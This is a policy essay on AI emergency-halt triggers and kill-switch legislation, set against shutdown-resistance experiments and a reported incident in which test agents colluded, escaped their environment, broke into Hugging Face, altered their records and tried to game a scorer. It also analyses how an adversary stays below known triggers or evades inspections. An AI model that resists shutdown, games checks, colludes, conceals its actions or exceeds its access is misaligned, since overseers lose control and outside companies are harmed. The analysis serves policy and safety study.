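Models therefore behave differently when a rule seems to apply, at least when the rule is a test of their honesty. This is limited evidence about emergency powers, because artificial tests tend to be recognisable, and a model that recognises one has not had to predict anything. A trigger based on a model's behaviour in ordinary use would be harder to recognise. But the frontier safety policies that Zhang and colleagues recommend for China apply protections when a model crosses a threshold in testing. A model would only have to hold back when it recognised the test to avoid such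 a trigger.

### Warning a model that it is about to shut down

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether AI models would allow a shutdown. Each model worked through simple maths problems on a computer and, partway through, read a notice that the computer would shut down when it asked for another problem. The models had enough access to interfere with the shutdown script, and some did so and carried on with the maths. In early runs with an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 interfered in 7 out of 100. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (September 2025) reported rates of up to 97 per cent for some combinations of model and wording.

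Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that the models were trying to preserve themselves, and in July 2025 they published *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They read the reasoning of Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro in Palisade's set-up and found that it was trying to finish the maths because it took the maths for its main instruction. When they rewrote the prompt to say clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, Gemini stopped interfering, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

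Palisade's September paper partly addresses this, because some models still interfered with shutdown when instructed not to. But the rates varied widely with how clear and strong the instruction was, and with whether the prompt hinted at self-preservation. Phrasing should have less effect on a model with a settled aim of staying switched on, so this sensitivity fits the DeepMind explanation better than a survival drive.

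In aviation, a rule set in advance says that a collision-avoidance system's resolution advisory overrides the controller's instructions. Similarly clear wording would be a simple and effective remedy if models resist shutdown because nobody has told them which instruction takes priority, but it would do very little if they resist for other reasons. The 2025 experiments mostly show resistance caused by unclear priority. Whatever the cause, a model used a notice of a coming halt to avoid it within the same task, although this required looking only one step ahead and the researchers had supplied the notice.

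### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The models included the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent (a model that works by itself with software tools) a program and a known flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability, and started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

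Instead, many of the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had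 joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks, but they did not use the method because of a rule they had inferred from the published paper on ExploitGym. They expected the scorer to go through the transcript of each run and fail any agent that had obtained the answer without using the assigned flaw. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026) in late July, had said the agents were seeking the answers to their tasks.

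The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records were for about 30 per cent. These figures are rough because an AI system classified the motives and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

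The agents were also wrong about the rule. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, and an agent could have submitted the answer it already had and received full marks.

So hundreds of agents changed their behaviour for days because they expected a check that nobody was running. The airport metal detectors had a similar effect when they pushed some groups from hijacking to kidnapping. If the agents had not expected the scorer, they would presumably have submitted their false results, leaving OpenAI with some worthless test scores but no intrusion at another company. Announcing a check may just move the misbehaviour somewhere worse.

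### How far the agents planned

The agents adjusted their behaviour to the rule they had read about. They expected the scorer to look for where the answer first appeared in a transcript, so they called any agent that had already seen the answer "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the transcripts also showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the record differed in places from what the agent had done. Every alteration that Wijk and colleagues found was an obvious small-scale test, though they could have missed subtler ones.

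Copies also planned together. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer set hundreds of others to work. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to try something whose result only the others could use. A few arranged for information about the scoring, which no agent could have learned alone, to reach the board after they had submitted their work and stopped running. These projects lasted about four days, continuing after the agents that began them had stopped, and they are the best evidence so far for the highest of the four levels.

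The agents' foresight had gaps, which matter as much to anyone designing a halt. They often reasoned about how to get past automatic checks, but usually only about the check blocking their next move. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, and the clearest examples of such reasoning involved giving malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions. The search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so.

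The agents were also poor at predicting interruptions. Their working environments sometimes reset without warning, and agents spent days collecting data on the resets. The patterns they announced did not hold, and the largest waves of resets still caught them unprepared. At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven of the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think some outside process ended them and saw no sign that any agent had expected it. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, one assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

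The agents prepared elaborately for a check they had read about and hardly at all for halts nobody had described to them. This is one incident, and the contrast could also have arisen because the agents' success depended on the scorer, while they had no particular reason to expect anyone to stop them. Still, it is some reason to think that present systems have difficulty preparing for an unannounced halt from outside.

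These findings have several limits. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts, and found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. Their remit ended on 13 July, and OpenAI says agents compromised more of its own systems in the following six days.

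### How capable current systems are

In February 2026, five months before the break-in, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control, though they were improving at relevant ones such as working autonomously. The events of July do not clearly refute this, because OpenAI and Hugging Face regained control and doing so was not extremely costly. But the February assessment also said that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By July, agents were running joint projects for days, and OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

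Cotra, one of the three investigators, is much more pessimistic in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She compares the incident with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, when single agents edited a test to pass it. She writes that July feels more than halfway from that cheating to an AI takeover, which she thinks would begin inside an AI company. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside such a company.

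Cotra concedes that the agents were "not trying very hard to be sneaky" and were not playing a long game. Her argument depends on how easily they could have done so if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. It is supported by the fact that the records they altered were the same ones people would later read. But hiding from people for months takes patience and good predictions about what they will do, and these agents managed a few days and predicted resets badly. Her "more than half" is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance.

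### The incident as an ordinary accident

Other commentators see no adversary in these events. The history in OpenAI's technical report reads like the prelude to an industrial accident. In May, OpenAI unintentionally gave agents tasks that they could not complete because they could not reach the files they needed. While looking for those files, agents began to leave each other notes on a shared internal service. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the service down. After finding that agents had compromised it, OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Its incident leaders had not understood what the messages meant. Axios' headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before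 Hugging Face breach* (2026), is a fair summary.

The test's design made matters worse. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the assigned flaw. The agents on the message board had usually been given one of these programs, so they had no legitimate way to succeed.

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a think-tank essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, borrows its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued after the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 that complex technological systems will produce accidents even under flawless management. The essay's main comparison is with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student released to gauge the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread far too fast, and it disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the network. The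 incident led to the first computer emergency response team. Perrow thought that inevitable accidents might be a reason to redesign or abandon a technology, but the essay argues that a society may prefer to accept the harm and learn from the failures, as it did in 1988.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, also rejects the account of machines gone rogue, but for a different reason. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that very basic engineering practices could have "perfectly prevented" the break-in. In her view, talk of autonomy or intent lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise noted that OpenAI's first disclosure was about capable models and did not mention negligence or a badly configured test environment.

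Perrow's theory conflicts with Khlaaf's complaint. If this was a normal accident in Perrow's sense, better engineering would only have postponed it, because such accidents happen even under flawless management. The alert of 27 June favours Khlaaf, because responders had the crucial fact in front of them and the run went on. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) takes a position between the two, describing the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks and also setting out how the models got around the company's controls.

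The accident reading explains well how the agents came to be where they were, but it explains less of what they did there. The Morris worm would have spread the same way whatever rules the network's managers had published, whereas the agents looked up a rule and organised days of work around it. An emergency planner doesn't need to settle whether this was intentional, because a halt designed for passive hazards already fails if the hazard's behaviour depends on the rule. The accident reading is right, though, that nobody has found an agent in these records whose aim was to escape human control; the agents were trying to pass a test.

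The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had by then recorded 44 cases in which large developers' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. The count is consistent with both Perrow's and Cotra's views, since Perrow would expect frequent accidents and Cotra would expect frequent warnings.

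### How a published plan reaches a model

Most emergency rules are deliberately made public. The New York Stock Exchange publishes its rules for trading halts so that traders can prepare for them, and ICAO publishes its ash bands so that airlines can plan around them. A legislature that writes a list of triggers into an AI law has to publish the list too. These texts can reach a model in two ways.

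Developers train language models on text, much of it from the public web. If a plan has been online for a while and lawyers and journalists have discussed it, that text probably includes the plan or discussion of it. A model can then reproduce the rule without internet access, although the version may be out of date. A model trained on the European ash bands before November 2025 would put the highest band at 4 milligrams per cubic metre and would lack the new service's figures of 5 and 10.

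A model with web access can look up the current text of published rules. ExploitGym provides the only direct evidence here that a published rule affected what agents did, and the rule concerned how a test was scored, not an emergency plan. The agents found the paper, inferred how OpenAI would check their work and acted on that inference, although OpenAI had set up the test differently.

Training can also pass on habits that no text describes. On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised service offline, and the fresh copy that replaced it contained none of the old messages. By 8 July agents had built a new message board by a different method. OpenAI points out that it had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier board was open. The model may have learned the habit then, though agents with the same problem might well have found the same solution again without that training. If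 the model did learn the habit in training, switching off the service could not have removed it. Similarly, a company that rehearses a shutdown on a model and later trains the model on records of the rehearsal might teach it what being shut down looks like.

Keeping an emergency plan secret would help only partly. Developers could leave it out of their training data, but they would also have to find every article that quotes it. Operators, auditors and courts need to read the plan, and traders and airlines cannot comply with a rule they have never seen. Planners should assume that a capable model knows whatever part of a plan is public but may have misunderstood it. The agents in July acted on a misreading and broke into another company as a result.

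## Staying below a known trigger

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were wrong about the scorer they expected. An agent that reads a rule correctly can more easily avoid a halt by doing as much as the rule allows and no more.

A fixed public trigger works well against passive hazards. Suppose that harmful events occur one after another, that each is equally likely to do any amount of harm from 0 to 100, and that the authorities halt the activity after any event above 40. Six in ten events exceed 40, so the first halt comes after an average of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, events. Total harm by then averages 50 ÷ 0.6, or about 83. The chance that ten events in a row all stay below 40 is about 1 in 9,500.

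An adversary who knows the trigger can keep the harm from each act just below it, at 39. Ten such acts do 390 in total harm without a halt, and the earlier acts don't make the next one any more likely to cause a halt.

The line limits how much he can do in each act, since without it he could do 100 each time, but it doesn't reveal that anyone dangerous is there. Lowering the line to 10 would hold him to about 90 over ten acts, but nine in ten chance events would then cause a halt.

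A watchful official might still notice ten events in a row below 40, because chance rarely produces such a run when large events are as common as they are in this example. If only one chance event in a hundred crossed that threshold, ten in a row would stay below it about 90 per cent of the time, and the opponent's record would look like chance.

American banks have long dealt with this problem. They must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Some customers split their money into smaller sums to avoid a report, which Congress made a crime in 1986. Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the House, was secretly paying a man to keep quiet about past misconduct. He withdrew $50,000 at a time until bank staff questioned him in 2012. According to his indictment, he then took out $952,000 in at least 106 withdrawals, each under $10,000. The pattern still attracted investigators, and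 he pleaded guilty in 2015.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act measures

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would create a standing emergency power over AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the drafting came before the disclosure.

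The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million, if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to keep the ability to stop the system from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, could order the company to use that ability after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither would have a veto.

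An order must be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu Agency explains that officials could start by limiting access or computing power and order a full shutdown only if necessary. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days.

Some of the triggers measure harm and others measure conduct.

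| Covered incident | What it measures | Could an opponent stay below it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths | Harm | Yes, at nine deaths per event, unless officials add events together |
| Unintended conduct that causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Harm | Yes, in the same way |
| Sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one | Conduct | No, but the trigger cannot arise until somebody gives the instruction |
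| Concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Conduct | No, but concealment that succeeds leaves officials nothing to find |
| Loss of control, meaning pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend | Conduct | No, but somebody has to establish what the system's goal is |

The harm triggers have the same weakness as the line at 40. Ten events of $90 million each would do $900 million of damage, but the bill has no time window and no rule for adding up events. The Secretary could read "conduct" as covering the whole series, while the company could argue that each event was a separate occurrence. One more sentence in the bill would settle this. Harm triggers also come late by design, because the damage has to occur and someone has to count it before they are met.

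The conduct triggers do better because they have no minimum size. A deployed model that tampered with a shutdown script, as o3 did in Palisade's experiments, would meet the sabotage trigger the first time, whether or not anyone came to harm. But somebody has to see the conduct, so the concealment trigger can catch only concealment that fails. That may be enough for present systems, since the July agents altered their records crudely and investigators found the alterations, but the trigger will become less effective as systems get better at hiding.

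The conduct triggers are also very broad. Many of the 44 cases METR recorded would probably qualify if they happened outside a test. No Secretary would shut down a major product dozens of times. Under the bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order, so even ten deaths would not compel a halt. In practice, the conduct triggers would let an official use judgement.

None of the triggers applies during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. Anadolu Agency concluded that the Hugging Face incident, which began in an evaluation, would not necessarily have activated the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and that the break-in involved a model OpenAI had not released. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce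 Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), however, Lieu's office presents the bill as addressing the problems that the break-in caused.

Lieu's office has an argument that the bill would apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent running its own code on another company's machines has left that environment. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale to the public. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and nearly all the agents involved ran on the unreleased model. A system that a company uses only internally could do a great deal before this law applied to it.

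*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), an essay in Lawfare, argues that nobody has made clear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The criticism is only partly fair to this bill, which is clear about who decides and fairly clear about what the company must switch off. The bill is least clear about when a shutdown is justified, the question that matters most against an adversary trying to stay below the trigger.

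### Rival proposals

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which adds little (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). PolicyRisk's summary, *FRONTIER Act*, puts the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

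These numbers are higher than Lieu's, but they are harder to stay below because they describe harm that could happen. An opponent who has killed nobody can still meet the FRONTIER Act's trigger if officials believe he is about to kill 51 people. To avoid the trigger, he would have to convince them that he couldn't or wouldn't do so.

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. Paul offered a committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy refused.

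California has gone furthest with a judged trigger. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order that asked officials and outside experts to study a kill switch but did not impose one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Two months later he announced the results, which include state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes the proposed trigger as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans will lose control. A shutdown order would take effect at once, pending court review, and officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

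The state could use this power only when a developer cannot or will not contain the danger, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. On 23 November, Newsom asked lawmakers to pass the legislation within 30 days, before he leaves office. Without it, California does not have this power.

By early December no version had become federal law. Lieu's bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, although his colleagues had just elected him to the fourth-ranking Democratic post in the House. He wanted a vote before the session ended. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act. Bills not passed before the new Congress meets in January lapse and must be reintroduced. Members of both parties supported some kind of kill switch, but WPXI's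 *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law might contain.

The disagreement is older than these bills. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), published in July 2025 by the research organisation RAND, reported that there were no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and companies also did not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Lawmakers have since proposed thresholds, but the finding still largely holds, because the damage thresholds in the two House bills differ by a factor of ten and California's plan has no figure. Somani and colleagues also warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant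 resources before anyone detects the risk, which counts against any trigger that waits for deaths.

### Countries that did not report outbreaks

If a trigger relies on reports, whoever writes them can avoid it without restraining their behavior. Lieu's bill gives a company 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. In July the agents' joint projects lasted about four days, so a company could report on time long after the danger had passed. Homeland Security could also investigate on its own, but it would need a reason to.

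The WHO also depends on reports, and governments have often had reason to keep quiet. Cholera brings travel and trade restrictions, and by one common estimate Peru lost $770 million in exports and tourism after its 1991 epidemic. Aid workers believed that later outbreaks in Ethiopia and Sudan were cholera, but the governments called them "acute watery diarrhoea". Doctors treat both in much the same way, but the outbreaks did not officially count as cholera without a confirmed laboratory result.

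China hid part of its SARS epidemic in 2003 by leaving military hospitals out of its case reports. In early April its health minister said that Beijing had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to the media that one military hospital alone had 60. On 20 April officials raised the city's total from 37 to 339, and the minister lost his job.

South Africa did the opposite in November 2021, when its scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, told the WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. Britain suspended flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries within about a day, and many other governments followed, although the WHO advised against travel bans. South African tour operators estimated they lost about a billion rand in bookings within 48 hours. The scientists said the lack of flights was also delaying the laboratory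 supplies they needed to track the variant. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's announcement, so the variant had already spread beyond the region.

The flight bans punished the country whose detection system worked. Governments that saw this would have good reason to sequence fewer samples next time, or to wait for another country to report first. Nobody can say how many did, because a country that doesn't sequence samples has no record of what it missed.

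An AI company would face a similar choice under Lieu's bill. The maximum fine for failing to report is $2 million a day, so a company whose system earns more than $730 million a year would lose more revenue from a day of shutdown than it would pay in fines for a day of not reporting. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, which equals the daily revenue of a system earning $7.3 billion a year. These comparisons overstate the temptation, because a shutdown saves running costs, the Attorney General can go to court, and a company that hid a disaster would risk much more than the fine. But a company unsure whether it had seen an incident could find it profitable not to find out.

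The exclusion for testing looks better in this light because, without it, the companies that tried hardest to provoke bad behaviour in their models would have the most incidents to report, and could protect themselves by testing less. The bill also exempts what companies tell the Secretary from freedom-of-information laws. California's plan would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A shorter deadline helps only if companies choose to look for incidents.

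### Judgement and running totals

A trigger that depends on officials' judgement gives an opponent no fixed threshold to stay below. Its most obvious drawback is delay. Guinea told the WHO about its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the Director-General did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. Officials also know they will be blamed for an unnecessary halt, and an opponent can try to influence their judgement directly. The persuasive AI system in Wasil and colleagues' scenario would not need to stay below a threshold if it could win over the officials who decide when to act.

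Emergency powers can combine a fixed threshold with official judgement. Requiring officials to act once the threshold is reached protects against their reluctance, and allowing them to act below it protects against an opponent who stays just under it. Lieu's bill allows officials to act but does not require them to.

Another remedy is to add up small events. Suppose the authorities in the example halt the activity once the running total of harm passes 100. The opponent who causes harm of 39 at a time reaches 117 on his third act, which triggers the halt. Chance events take 2.72 events on average (exactly *e*) to pass 100, and by then the harm averages 136. The running total is therefore slower than the fixed line against chance, but the authorities can use both.

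An opponent who knows about the total can stop at 100 and wait for the count to start again. American market-wide trading halts, for example, measure each day's fall from the previous day's close, so four consecutive daily falls of 6.9 per cent would take almost a quarter off the index without triggering one. A longer window lowers the rate at which an opponent can do harm, but it also keeps old accidents in the count, so an ordinary new one may cause a halt.

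Adding up acts also requires knowing which ones belong together. Banks combine one customer's cash deposits over a day, and money launderers respond by sending many people to many branches. A separate total for each of the July agents would have missed most of what they did together. A developer could add up the acts of every copy of its own model, but no company could do that across its competitors' models, so a government would have to.

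### Levels that nobody can learn

The authorities could also hide the line. Suppose that for every event they draw a new level at random between 0 and 100 and halt the activity if the harm exceeds it. An act of size *h* then causes a halt with probability *h*/100, so on average the opponent manages 100/*h* acts, counting the one that stops him. His expected total is

*h* × 100/*h* = 100

The size of the acts cancels out. Small acts give him more of them and large acts fewer, and neither choice gets him further.

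| Rule | Average harm from chance events, up to the first halt | Harm from an opponent who does 39 per act |
|---|---|---|
| Halt after any event above 40 | 83 | 390 after ten acts, with no halt |
| Halt when the running total passes 100 | 136 | 117, with a halt on the third act |
| Halt above a level drawn afresh for each event | 100 | 100 on average, up to the first halt |

A fixed trigger level works best when events happen only by chance, because a random level sometimes halts a trivial event or lets a terrible one pass. A random level is worth having only if someone may be choosing the size of the event.

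A secret level that never changes is much weaker than one that is redrawn. An opponent who does 39 and sees nothing happen learns that 39 is safe and can repeat it forever. If the level is drawn once between 0 and 100, there is a 61 per cent chance that his first try at 39 will succeed. The protection comes from redrawing the level, so the authorities would need to hide only the latest draw. They could publish the method and would not have to keep it out of a model's training data.

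Secret criteria are not unusual. The US tax authority, for example, does not reveal the formula that helps it choose which returns to audit. But a secret formula that leads to an audit is easier to defend in court than one that deprives a company of its main product, and companies would object, with some justification, that they cannot comply with criteria they cannot see. Hidden checks can also push behaviour in odd directions. The July agents were trying to guess how a hidden scorer worked when they attacked Hugging Face.

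### Random inspection

Inspection at random times works on the same principle. Suppose an agent gains 1 from breaking a rule if nobody checks, and loses 9 if an inspector catches it. If the inspector checks with probability *p*, the agent's expected gain is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 9 = 1 − 10*p*

This is negative when *p* is above 0.1, so checking slightly more than one act in ten is enough to deter violations. If a check finds a violation only half the time, deterrence requires checking more than one act in five.

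The inspector also has to keep checking when nothing seems to be wrong. Suppose a check costs the inspector 1, a missed violation costs the inspector 20, and the agent's penalty for being caught is 9. If violations are rarer than one in twenty, checking costs more than it saves, and an inspector who decides afresh each day will cut checks until violations return. The two sides settle where the inspector checks 10 per cent of the time and the agent breaks the rule 5 per cent of the time. Raising the penalty to 99 lets the inspector check only 1 per cent of the time, but the agent still breaks the rule 5 per cent of the time. With the penalty at 9, the violations stop if the inspector is bound in advance to check more than 10 per cent of the time, whatever the recent record. A standing rule can bind the inspector in this way.

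An agent that knows when an inspector is coming can evade these measures. During the SARS epidemic, hospital staff in Beijing told reporters that they had driven patients around the city in ambulances while WHO inspectors visited. A recognisable test gives an AI model the same warning. Sampling the records of ordinary work afterwards is safer, because the agent cannot tell in advance which records somebody will read. The inspector also has to be willing to find problems. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies, CalMatters reports. California's advisers suggest that state officials might assign auditors to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own.

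Deterrence fails if the agent does not care whether the inspector catches it. If its loss from being caught is 0 instead of 9, no checking rate below 100 per cent deters it. A very large prize has nearly the same effect. If breaking the rule is worth 100 to the agent and the loss stays at 9, the inspector has to check more than about 92 per cent of the time. Some of the July agents put other copies' success before their own, and an agent whose run is about to end may have little left to lose.

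The inspector will still discover such an agent eventually. If the inspector checks one act in ten and recognises what it finds, the first discovery comes on the tenth act on average. At 39 harm per act, the agent will have done 390 harm by then, as much as in ten acts under the fixed line, but the harm will have been discovered.

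## Acting before the trigger is reached

An opponent who expects a halt can also act before it comes. Stock markets are the best place to study this, because part of the danger there comes from people who know the rule. As prices near a known trigger, traders hurry to sell while they still can, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

### Why traders hurry

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, gave the idea its standard form. In his model, traders must sell for reasons of their own and have no special knowledge of what the shares are worth. When they expect no halt, they spread their sales over time, because selling a lot at once pushes the price down. When the price gets close to a trigger, they sell earlier than they would like.

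A simplified example shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose a trader has to sell 100 shares, some now and the rest in an hour. Selling *x* shares at once costs him *x*²/100 in lower prices, so two lots of 50 cost 50 in total, while one lot of 100 costs 100. Each share he is stuck with after a halt costs him 2. If *h* is the probability of a halt within the hour, his expected cost is

*x*²/100 + (1 − *h*)(100 − *x*)²/100 + 2*h*(100 − *x*)

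which is lowest when *x* = 100/(2 − *h*). He sells 50 shares now if a halt is impossible, 67 if it is as likely as not, and 83 if its probability is 0.8. Other traders make the same calculation, so the price falls faster, *h* rises and they all sell more.

Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers two linked markets, a busy one and a smaller one. Some traders move to the smaller market and price swings increase there, so the rule moves some of the disruption to that market as well as making it happen sooner.

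*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) derives the effect in a model market with no panic and no hidden information. Investors disagree only about how fast dividends will grow, and the optimists may borrow to buy shares. Nobody can sell while the market is closed, so optimists in debt could lose more than they own, and they therefore have to be out of debt when trading stops. To repay, they must sell to the pessimists, and the price must drop until the pessimists are willing to hold the shares. Optimists foresee this and start selling well before the price reaches the trigger.

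The prospect of a halt therefore lowers prices and makes them more volatile, even on days when no halt occurs. It raises the chance of reaching the trigger only slightly when the price is far away, and by more as the price gets closer. A tight trigger still partly works, since it makes very large gaps between a day's highest and lowest price less likely. Chen and his co-authors warn from their model that regulators who choose a trigger by counting how often the market fell that far in the past will underestimate how often it will be reached, because traders in those years were not selling early to avoid a halt.

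### China, January 2016

China made roughly this mistake. Its CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, lost 45 per cent between June and August 2015. In September regulators asked for comments on a market-wide circuit breaker, and after receiving them they cut the first halt from 30 minutes to 15. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the index moved 5 per cent in either direction from the previous day's close, and would end for the day if it moved 7 per cent. The rule took effect at the start of 2016.

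On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5 per cent level at 1:12 p.m. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, it had fallen 7 per cent and the market closed. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reported that turnover peaked in the final minute. Luan Shaofei, a Shanghai fund manager, told Bloomberg that investors "feared that they wouldn't be able to sell" once the breaker came on.

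On Thursday 7 January the index had fallen 5 per cent by 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening. Trading stopped for a quarter of an hour, resumed, and about a minute later, at 9:58, stopped for the day. Regulators suspended the rule from the next day. In the four trading days it was in force, Chinese shares lost more than a tenth of their value.

Investors had other reasons to sell that week. Figures published on the Monday showed manufacturing shrinking for a fifth month, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was expected to end within days. Two closures in two attempts could also have been chance. According to Bloomberg, the index moved 5 per cent on 20 occasions between June and early September 2015, when no breaker was in force, and on half of those it went past 7 per cent. At that rate, both of January's 5 per cent moves would have gone on to 7 per cent by chance one time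 in four. The speed of the second falls is harder to explain by chance.

### What researchers found in the Chinese data

Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, examined all four halts, two on each day. Using more than 30 million records of individual trades, they ran over 150,000 logit regressions, which estimate how the probability of a yes-or-no outcome changes with circumstances. Prices were more likely to fall further as the market neared a trigger. This effect was stronger near the 7 per cent level, which ended trading for the day, than near the 5 per cent level, which stopped it for 15 minutes. That fits the theory, since being locked in overnight is worse than being locked in briefly.

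Xiang and Lu allowed for two other explanations, the daily price limits on individual Chinese shares and some traders' habit of selling whatever is falling. But their 30 million trades come from only two bad days, and everyone selling on 4 January had read the same news.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied second-by-second trading in index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. They found no magnet effect in the direction of prices or in ordinary volatility as the index approached 5 per cent. But jumps, sudden moves too large for normal volatility to explain, became more frequent. In the last ten trading days of 2015 they detected 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes of trading (0.48 per cent of minutes). In the four days with the breaker they detected 10 in 624 minutes (1.60 per cent), and the average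 jump was more than twice as large.

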